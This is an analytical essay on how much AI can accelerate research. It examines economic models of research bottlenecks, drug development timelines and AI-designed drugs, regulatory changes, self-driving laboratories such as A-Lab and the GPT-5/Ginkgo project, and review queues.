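Hall's point challenges the model as well as supporting it. Jones's calculations assume a fixed list of tasks, so they leave out any new work that AI creates and the possibility that researchers reorganise their work so that they no longer need some of the slow tasks.

When factories electrified, the larger gain came from new layouts. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, draws the same lesson for AI. He thinks most firms are still adding it to their existing ways of working, and will gain more when they redesign them.

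AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, illustrates both the promise and the limits of redesign. It replaced laboratory work that could take years with a computation that takes seconds. But Jones points out that designing a drug still requires many experiments once the shape is known, so AlphaFold alone has not sped up the whole process much.

Oettl's own model divides innovation into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, producing a design and testing it. It multiplies their productivities together. This looks similar to Jones's model but has very different consequences, because making one stage ten times as productive makes the total ten times as large, however poor the other stages are. Oettl writes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. A bad stage does lower the total, but his formula puts no limit on what improving the other stages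 can achieve.

His own examples are hard to reconcile with that. He argues that AI has transformed drug design by screening billions of candidate molecules, and that the bottleneck has moved to clinical trials. AI can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to decide what the chip is for and find out whether factories can make it reliably. A harmonic mean describes both cases better than a product. Software is the exception, because testing also happens on a computer and AI can go through all four stages thousands of times.

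*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) divides research into tasks, as Jones does, but combines them with a geometric mean, which corresponds to a θ of zero. In this model, if AI does a third of the tasks and becomes a million times as productive at them, total research effort rises a hundredfold, holding the amounts of AI and labour fixed. Under Jones's usual assumptions, the gain could never exceed a factor of 2.25.

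Unlike Jones, they account for firms' ability to change what they research. Combining similar ideas is safer but yields small improvements, while combining distant ideas fails more often but can yield a radical innovation. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors replace a new product sooner, which shortens the time it earns a profit. Under certain conditions, firms therefore become more ambitious as AI starts to do more of their research, then less ambitious once it does a great deal.

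There is some evidence that AI changes what scientists study, but it is mixed on whether AI narrows or broadens research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues (2026) in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, and three times as many papers need not mean three times as much knowledge. Hill and Stein (2026), by contrast, found that AlphaFold 2 shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

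### Prices, time and the long run

Jones also assumes that wages and equipment prices stay the same, which he thinks is reasonable because research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. But if many laboratories save money on machines and use it to try to hire more scientists, they may mostly bid up scientists' pay. The 1.5-fold gain from moving the budget depends on finding more people to do the slow tasks. If there are none to hire, the limits of 2.25, 4 and 225 each fall by a third, to 1.5, about 2.7 and 150.

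Moving money also can't help with work that has to happen in order. Jones measures progress per dollar, and his model has no waiting times, so it suits fields with many separate projects better than a single project with a long chain of experiments.

On the other hand, the formula holds the total research budget constant, but firms and governments may spend more if AI makes each dollar of research more productive. In the model, doubling the budget initially doubles progress, though in practice some of the extra teams would probably duplicate one another's work.

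All of these speed-ups describe the moment just after AI improves. The later pace of research depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder, which Jones represents with another parameter, φ (phi). When φ is above zero, past progress speeds up further progress, and when it is below zero, past progress slows it because researchers have already found the easier ideas. For example, if φ is −1, doubling the level already reached halves the pace. With a constant budget, an initial speed-up of 2.25 would then shrink towards 1.5, because researchers would reach the harder problems sooner.

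When progress is measured as percentage growth, as with income per person or the number of transistors on a chip, the boost to the growth rate fades if φ is below one, and Jones cites evidence that it is for both. A single improvement in AI would therefore raise growth more at first than later, and keeping growth high would take further improvements or larger budgets. Amodei expects AI to gradually find ways around slow experiments, which would counteract this fading. In Jones's terms, it would raise the share of tasks that machines can do, which his calculations show to be the most effective way to speed up research.

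## How much faster can new medicines be developed?

Medicines are a good test of whether AI can find ways around slow experiments, because regulators require a long series of them. Researchers start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the most promising molecules in cells and animals and choose one as the "preclinical candidate", which must pass further safety tests before it is given to people. In phase 1 trials, researchers check its safety and find a dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in far more patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell it.

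### From target to approval

The table uses the FDA's figures for the three phases, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) gives the traditional time for the first step as three to four years. The times for animal tests and review are approximate.

| Step | People tested | Typical time | Share that move on | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
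| Finding a target and designing a molecule | None | 3–4 years | – | Thinking, with rounds of laboratory tests |
| Final animal tests | None | 1–2 years | – | Biology |
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Several months | 70% | Biology |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Recruitment and biology |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Recruitment and biology |
| Regulator's decision | None | 8–12 months | Most | Review |

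At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a lower estimate for cancer drugs, that fewer than 5 per cent pass all three phases, and that the phases take 10.8 years on average and cost $671 million, including the cost of failures and capital. The table leaves out the time companies lose between phases.

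Suppose a cancer drug takes 3.5 years to design, 1.5 years in animal tests, 10.8 years in trials and one year in review, or 16.8 years in all. If AI made design instantaneous, the drug would still take 13.3 years, so the process would be only 1.26 times as fast.

Recruiting patients for a trial can take longer than the treatment being tested. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, writes that academic researchers often need years to enrol enough people, and longer if they need patients with rare characteristics. Before recruiting, they wait 12 to 18 months for a grant and many months for ethical approval and data agreements.

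### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster new medicines can be developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December.

| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
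|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Manufacture of test doses, animal tests, permission for a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Phases 1 and 2, until phase 3 began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, until the first result on effectiveness | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Preparing the application | 16–30 November | 14 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Design took less than 1 per cent of the 342 days, so faster design could have saved two days at most. Design was quick because scientists had done most of the thinking earlier. They had spent decades learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. They had also learned from work on a related virus how to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

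Most of the time saved came from running steps in parallel. Phase 3 began before phase 2 had finished, and factories produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies normally avoid this because they lose what they spent if the trial fails. The US government took on much of that risk through Operation Warp Speed and backed several vaccines in case some failed. Elsewhere, Merck abandoned two candidates in January 2021, and a German vaccine from CureVac, which also used messenger RNA, turned out to be only 48 per cent effective.

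Some of the waiting was unavoidable. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second. The FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the final dose. Moderna also had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. It enrolled about 30,000 people, and its first analysis used 95 cases of Covid-19, 90 of them in the placebo group.

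The COVID-19 vaccines are a poor guide to how fast most other drugs can be developed. The virus was spreading so fast that trials had enough cases within months, and volunteers were easy to find. A trial of a drug meant to slow dementia has to run until patients get worse, which can take years. Emergency authorisation also required less evidence than full approval, which Moderna's vaccine received only in January 2022.

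### Better candidates

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so choosing better ones could matter more than finding them faster. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why drug research became much less efficient while its tools improved. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years.

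Their explanation depends on "predictive validity", which is how well a test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking that a later, more definitive test would give. For drugs, the definitive test is how they perform in people. Scannell and Bosley measure predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means the test ranks candidates no better than chance and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

They then simulated a search for rare good candidates. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, for instance from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the success rate of the chosen candidates more than testing ten times as many. In one example, a tenth of candidates are good and each test accepts the top tenth. Researchers using one test with a correlation of 0.9 screen 14 candidates for each good one they find, while those using three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, screen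 70. When the correlation is very low, even a thousand times more screening barely helps, because candidates with high scores are only slightly more likely than others to work in people.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average predictive validity of laboratory models has fallen because models that predict human results well lead to good drugs, after which companies have less reason to work on those diseases. The remaining diseases are the ones with poor models. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured predictive validity across the industry over time. The simulation shows only that a small fall in validity could have cancelled out large gains in efficiency.

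Other evidence does suggest that early research is a weak guide. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that an attempt to reproduce the main findings of 53 landmark cancer studies succeeded for only six. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, animal results in stroke research have shown no sign of carrying over to patients, despite massive investment.

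We can use the FDA's pass rates to estimate the benefit of better choices. This table follows a hundred drugs from the start of phase 1, and its first three rows use a phase 3 pass rate of 30 per cent.

| Case | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's pass rates | 70 | 23 | 7 |
| 90% pass phase 1 | 90 | 30 | 9 |
| 50% pass phase 2 | 70 | 35 | 10.5 |
| 50% pass phase 2 and 50% pass phase 3 | 70 | 35 | 17.5 |

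In the last case, a company runs two phase 3 programmes for every success, compared with more than three now. Discovering drugs faster without choosing them better would supply 200 drugs instead of 100 and produce 14 successes, but it would need twice as many trials, patients and doctors. If trial capacity is the bottleneck, most of the extra drugs would have to wait to be tested.

A more effective drug is also quicker to test because its trial needs fewer patients. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

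If AI only designs more molecules for the same unreliable tests, the industry could repeat the disappointment of the 1980s and 1990s. AI that predicted how people respond to drugs would be much more valuable, but it would have to learn from human data, which accumulate slowly.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

AI has shortened the first step. The best-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target discovery to a preclinical candidate took about 18 months, which is about two years less than the traditional time. By the company's own account in *AI Meets IPF*, human testing began 30 months after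 the project started.

A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) then reported a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, mainly to check safety. The 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Between 72 and 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo.

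The result that attracted attention was a secondary one, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. The difference between the groups was about 119 ml, with an interval of roughly −11 to 249 ml, calculated from the two group intervals. The drug may well work, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

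There are other reasons for caution. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose finished the course, and that seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems. Four of those seven were also taking nintedanib, an existing treatment for the disease. If patients who were doing badly were more likely to leave, the average could overstate the drug's benefit. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that all the patients lived in China and that results on quality of life were "largely inconclusive".

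A phase 3 trial of rentosertib should provide more evidence. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The project began in about 2019, so getting from there to approval would take at least ten years, even with the two years that AI saved at the start.

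Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Takeda, which owns it, says about 70 per cent of patients in its phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a separate phase 3 trial against Sotyktu, an existing pill, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*). The FDA is due to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027.

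How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is disputed. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed definition of "AI-discovered". Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, so researchers already knew that the target mattered in psoriasis. Its success suggests that computers can help design a better molecule, but is little evidence of whether AI can find new targets.

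No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, in November 2026. China had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a Covid-19 pill, by September. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that the drug took three and a half years to go from discovery of the candidate to the end of trials. The developers used a chemical method that predates modern AI to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to more than 100 promising molecules. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine worked well in tests. AI saved a lot of laboratory work and helped refine the molecule, but the trials were short largely because most patients with mild Covid-19 recover within weeks, so researchers soon know whether a drug has helped.

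Several other drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial. Exscientia dropped a cancer drug, and BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug failed. Development of DSP-1181, another early AI-designed drug, stopped after phase 1 despite a good safety record, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

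Few AI-generated molecules have been tested in people. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 had passed phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, about 40 per cent of an even smaller group passed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which is mostly what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI doesn't yet predict any better than people do. Another explanation for the phase 1 results is that AI companies have mostly chosen well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

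The comparison also depends on which historical rate is used. If the 24 molecules were a random sample, 21 passes would be consistent with a true pass rate of about 68 to 97 per cent, which includes the FDA's figure of 70 per cent for all drugs. In phase 2, the 40 per cent rate is about the same as the historical average the analysis used, but would look like an improvement on the FDA's 33 per cent. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a newer figure of 45 per cent for companies built around AI, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, though again from limited data.

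Drug companies seem unsure too. Several partnerships they announced in 2025 were nominally worth more than $5 billion each, but Singh found that the companies paid only 2 per cent of that upfront. The rest depends on the drugs succeeding.

### Changes to the rules

Regulators have made several changes since the start of 2025 that could save time. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher meant to cut its review of drugs it considers national priorities from 10–12 months to one or two. The first approval with a voucher came on 9 December 2025, for the antibiotic Augmentin XR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*. Augmentin XR combines two ingredients that doctors have used for decades. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can assess a wholly new drug as quickly, and even if they can, the voucher saves less than a year.

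The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before approving a drug, though since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In February 2026 its leaders said that one would become the default. Requiring only one reduces costs and frees patients for other trials, but often saves little time because companies tend to run the two in parallel. It also makes approving a useless drug more likely. By the usual statistical standard, such a drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two.

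Governments have also tried to get trials started sooner. In September 2025 China introduced a 30-working-day review for applications to test certain innovative drugs, half the usual limit. New British rules that combine the scientific and ethical reviews of a trial took effect in April 2026.

The FDA also plans to replace many animal tests for antibody drugs with computer models and tests on human cells. Scannell and Bosley's reasoning implies that this will help only if the replacements predict human results at least as well as the animal tests do. A faster but less accurate test could add more time than it saves, because more drugs would later fail in trials.

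Rules on AI have changed more slowly. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance with seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. The guidance doesn't cover AI in early discovery. In December 2025 the agency qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, one that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have since published ten principles for AI in drug development. These measures clarify what evidence companies may use, but they don't shorten the time patients spend in a trial. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that turnover among the FDA's leaders has also made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

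### How much of the delay is a choice?

The parts of a project that don't involve waiting for biology give good reason to treat the delays as a policy choice. Rentosertib's first phase 3 dose came fifteen months after its phase 2a results were published, a gap longer than the 52 weeks of treatment that each phase 3 patient will receive. That treatment takes up only one of the three to four years that the lead investigator expects before approval, and much of the rest goes on recruitment, analysis and review. The trial has 47 centres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, so each needs to recruit only about seven patients.

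Governments could shorten these waits by paying for permanent networks of trial centres, agreeing standard contracts in advance or reviewing data as they arrive. Blekhman similarly thinks faster grants and approvals would help academic research more than better AI would. His example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. Much of the speed comes from approved protocols, its own animal facility and veterinarians on standby.

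But some evidence takes time however well people organise the work. If a harm takes five years to appear, a trial has to last five years to detect it, however many people take part. A trial can also miss a rare harm because it has too few participants. If nobody among 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000. Doctors recognised the rare heart inflammation that messenger RNA vaccines can cause in young men only after millions of people had received them. A larger trial would have found it sooner.

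Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes earlier, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Surrogate endpoints can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. When researchers counted deaths in a trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

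AI may find better surrogates by combining many measurements, and these would shorten trials much more than faster review would. But to confirm that a surrogate predicts long-term outcomes, researchers need data from patients who were followed until those outcomes occurred. They can use old records if earlier trials measured the right things in patients who took similar drugs. Those records may not apply to a drug that works in a new way.

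Regulators can also approve a drug on early evidence and require the company to keep studying it, as with conditional approval. Patients then get the drug years sooner, but they bear the risk that it doesn't work or causes harm nobody has seen yet. That risk is easier to justify for a fatal disease with no treatment than for psoriasis, where patients already have other drugs.

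## Can automated laboratories speed up physical experiments?

Drug trials need patients, but the earlier steps in medicine, and most work in chemistry and materials science, happen at a laboratory bench. How much AI speeds up these fields depends partly on whether robots can take over this work. Self-driving laboratories attempt this by having software choose the experiments and robots run them. The idea is older than today's AI. In 2004, Ross King and colleagues described a "robot scientist" that planned and ran its own experiments on yeast genes.

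### How the loop works

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the steps of the cycle. The software keeps a model of the results so far, selects the next experiment and turns it into instructions for the machines. Robots then mix, heat or grow the samples, instruments measure them, and the software updates its model with the new results.

The usual way to choose experiments is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of each untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software then picks recipes that look promising or whose results would greatly reduce uncertainty. Some newer laboratories also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan experiments and operate equipment. This makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong command can damage a machine or waste scarce materials.

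Robots save handling time and work through nights and weekends, when samples would otherwise wait. Software shortens the time between seeing one result and planning the next test. But neither makes reactions run or materials age faster. Blekhman notes that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some of the mice give a useful result only once they are old. Reagents and specialised instruments also take time to arrive.

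The table shows a hypothetical round of an experiment, in hours.

| Part of the round | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next test | 8 | 1 |
| Preparing and measuring samples | 6 | 2 |
| Waiting for staff or a free machine | 14 | 1 |
| Reaction or growth | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 24 |

Automation makes this round twice as fast. If the growth took 20 days instead of 20 hours, saving the same number of hours would make the round only 1.05 times as fast.

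### Fewer experiments

For slow experiments, needing fewer of them helps much more than handling them faster. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how many experiments the software saves. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

AF = n_ref / n_AL

Here *n_AL* is the number of experiments the software needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and *n_ref* is the number a reference method needs. The median factor in the literature was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. If a laboratory runs its tests one at a time and needs only a sixth as many as the reference method, the speed-up in the example rises from 2 to 12 for the 20-hour reaction, and from 1.05 to 6.3 for the 20-day one.

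But needing a sixth as many experiments doesn't always mean finishing six times sooner. Most of the studies compared the software with random choice. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all its random tests at once, while the software needs the results of each batch before it can choose the next. In that case, the software saves materials and machine time but might finish later.

Random choice is also easy to beat. In a simple search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. A harder test used existing data on a chemical reaction with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists got 15 per cent higher yields than the software in the first five experiments, but on average the software overtook them by the fifteenth. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

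Only 7 of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list come from studies that ran both searches with physical experiments. Those seven have a higher median, 18, but three come from one research group, and teams may not have published disappointing results.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Materials science has the best-known and most thoroughly disputed claims about automated discovery. In November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. GNoME predicted that 380,000 were stable, meaning they should not decompose into other compounds. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals by then, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. This is some evidence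 that the predictions were sound, but 736 is only about 0.2 per cent of 380,000.

On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023). Their A-Lab used robots to mix and heat powders, and software to analyze the products and adjust failed recipes. Chemistry World reports that the lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and that the team counted 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

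The software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so a chemist can compare the pattern with the one a target compound should give. But different materials can give nearly the same pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

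Many of the disputed cases involved disorder. GNoME and similar systems often predict crystals in which two elements occupy separate, regular positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals.

The Berkeley team later corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. That leaves 36 confirmed successes among 57 targets, or 63 per cent, down from the original 71 per cent.

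Reviewers checked the new analysis, but it came from the original team and conflicts with Leeman and colleagues' view that most of the products were misidentified. The safest conclusion is that A-Lab can make many of its target compounds with little human help. Its results are not good evidence that robots have sped up the discovery of new compounds. The robots' speed also made interpretation the weakest step, since experts had to examine by hand what the laboratory had produced in 17 days.

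GNoME's list drew similar criticism. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. They picked ten of the list's stable crystals at random and matched each to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical version. About 11 per cent of the entries contain highly radioactive elements, some available only in tiny amounts. DeepMind stands by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

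A third claim is less credible. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that a large company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

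GNoME's list and A-Lab's compounds show what a system can produce, but of these studies only the MIT paper claimed to measure how much more a real research department discovered. Without it, materials science has very little direct evidence of this kind, and any estimate that relied on the 44 per cent figure needs another basis.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a larger recent demonstration, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 model chose the mixtures of ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best recipe made a green fluorescent protein, a standard test case, for $422 per gram. This was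 40 per cent less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 per gram, and the yield was 27 per cent higher.

The project tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. A human team would have struggled to test that many. GPT-5's designs were reliable enough for testing at this scale. Only 2 of 480 plates had serious design flaws, partly because other software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.

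The biological reactions usually ran for 20 hours, so six in a row would take only five days of the project's six months. Other factors must account for the rest, such as limited machine capacity, preparing materials, ordering new reagents and improving the process. The last three rounds took just two months, so a second project could probably go faster.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract before the fourth round. In that round, GPT-5 also received internet access, more data and the paper that described the $698 recipe. Results then improved sharply, but because so much changed at once, it's hard to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed.

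The headline figures also come from small tubes that staff tested by hand. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in those tubes, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, where less oxygen probably reached the mixture. The $698 figure is a calculation from the earlier paper, not a new measurement at Ginkgo. The team also tried another of its best recipes on twelve other proteins. A standard test detected only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

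Everyone who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, so an independent laboratory should repeat the work before anyone relies on the exact saving. A comparison with Bayesian optimisation on the same robots would also help, because the paper doesn't show that GPT-5 chose experiments better than cheaper software would have. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. The project supports this for reactions that take a day, but provides little evidence about experiments that take months.

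University laboratories have also raised throughput. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide, running the tests in parallel. Scientists could inspect the software's model and correct it where it conflicted with their knowledge of chemistry. Carnegie Mellon University is instead sharing more than 80 major instruments in one automated facility. This could help researchers who can't afford their own robots, though they may have to wait their turn.

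### AI instructions for people at the bench

In laboratories without robots, AI can still tell a person what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these people, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA, together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, because the researchers wanted to know whether AI could help novices acquire dangerous skills.

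The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, though this is weaker evidence than the main result because they had not planned the analysis in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval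 from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

Some of the difficulty arose because the AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so results from mid-2025 models are a poor guide to how much AI could help now. Other problems may be harder to fix with a better chatbot. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The trial also provides little evidence about experienced scientists, who already have those skills.

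### Simulation in place of experiment

A good simulation avoids even the reaction and growth times that robots can't shorten. AlphaFold is the best example, since it often lets biologists skip measuring a protein's shape. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over nearly fifty years and placed in a public archive. Oettl says AI does well at this kind of search when there are too many possibilities to try them all, a clear goal, and enough data or a way to simulate it. Protein structure met all three conditions, but the third is much harder to meet for a drug's effects on a whole patient.

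Simulation can also work where scientists know the underlying physics well. The US has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, and relies heavily on computer models to check that its weapons would still work. Those models draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and scientists still check the models with smaller experiments.

GNoME shows how a simulation can mislead even with plenty of data. According to Berkeley Lab, it built on a decade of work on the Materials Project, a public database. But Cheetham and Seshadri point out that the calculations treat crystals as if at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Real crystals form in hot furnaces, where heat favours random arrangements of similar atoms. Running the same calculation on more crystals would repeat the error.

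An imperfect simulation can still help a laboratory decide what to test, but as with drug candidates, the accuracy of the screening matters more than its speed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials are good. A laboratory that tests at random needs 100 tests on average to find each good one. If a simulation narrows the list to 100 candidates and keeps 8 of the good ones, the laboratory needs only 12.5 tests for each. If the simulation keeps just one, the laboratory still needs 100 tests to find it and misses the other nine.

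Automated laboratories could help by producing the data that simulations lack. OpenAI and Ginkgo's project generated almost 150,000 data points in six months, including results from failed recipes, which scientists often leave out of their papers. Automation helps most when each measurement is quick, and less when it takes years, as in tests of how a battery declines.

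## What happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it?

A-Lab's robots made samples faster than experts could interpret them. Software and mathematics now have the same problem, because AI can produce in hours work that takes people days to check. A simple queue model shows how the delays build up.

Suppose a team can review 10 items a day on average, whether they are computer code, research papers or reports of security flaws. If items arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average number of days from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

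W = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average days in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |
| Above 10 | Grows without end | Grows without end |

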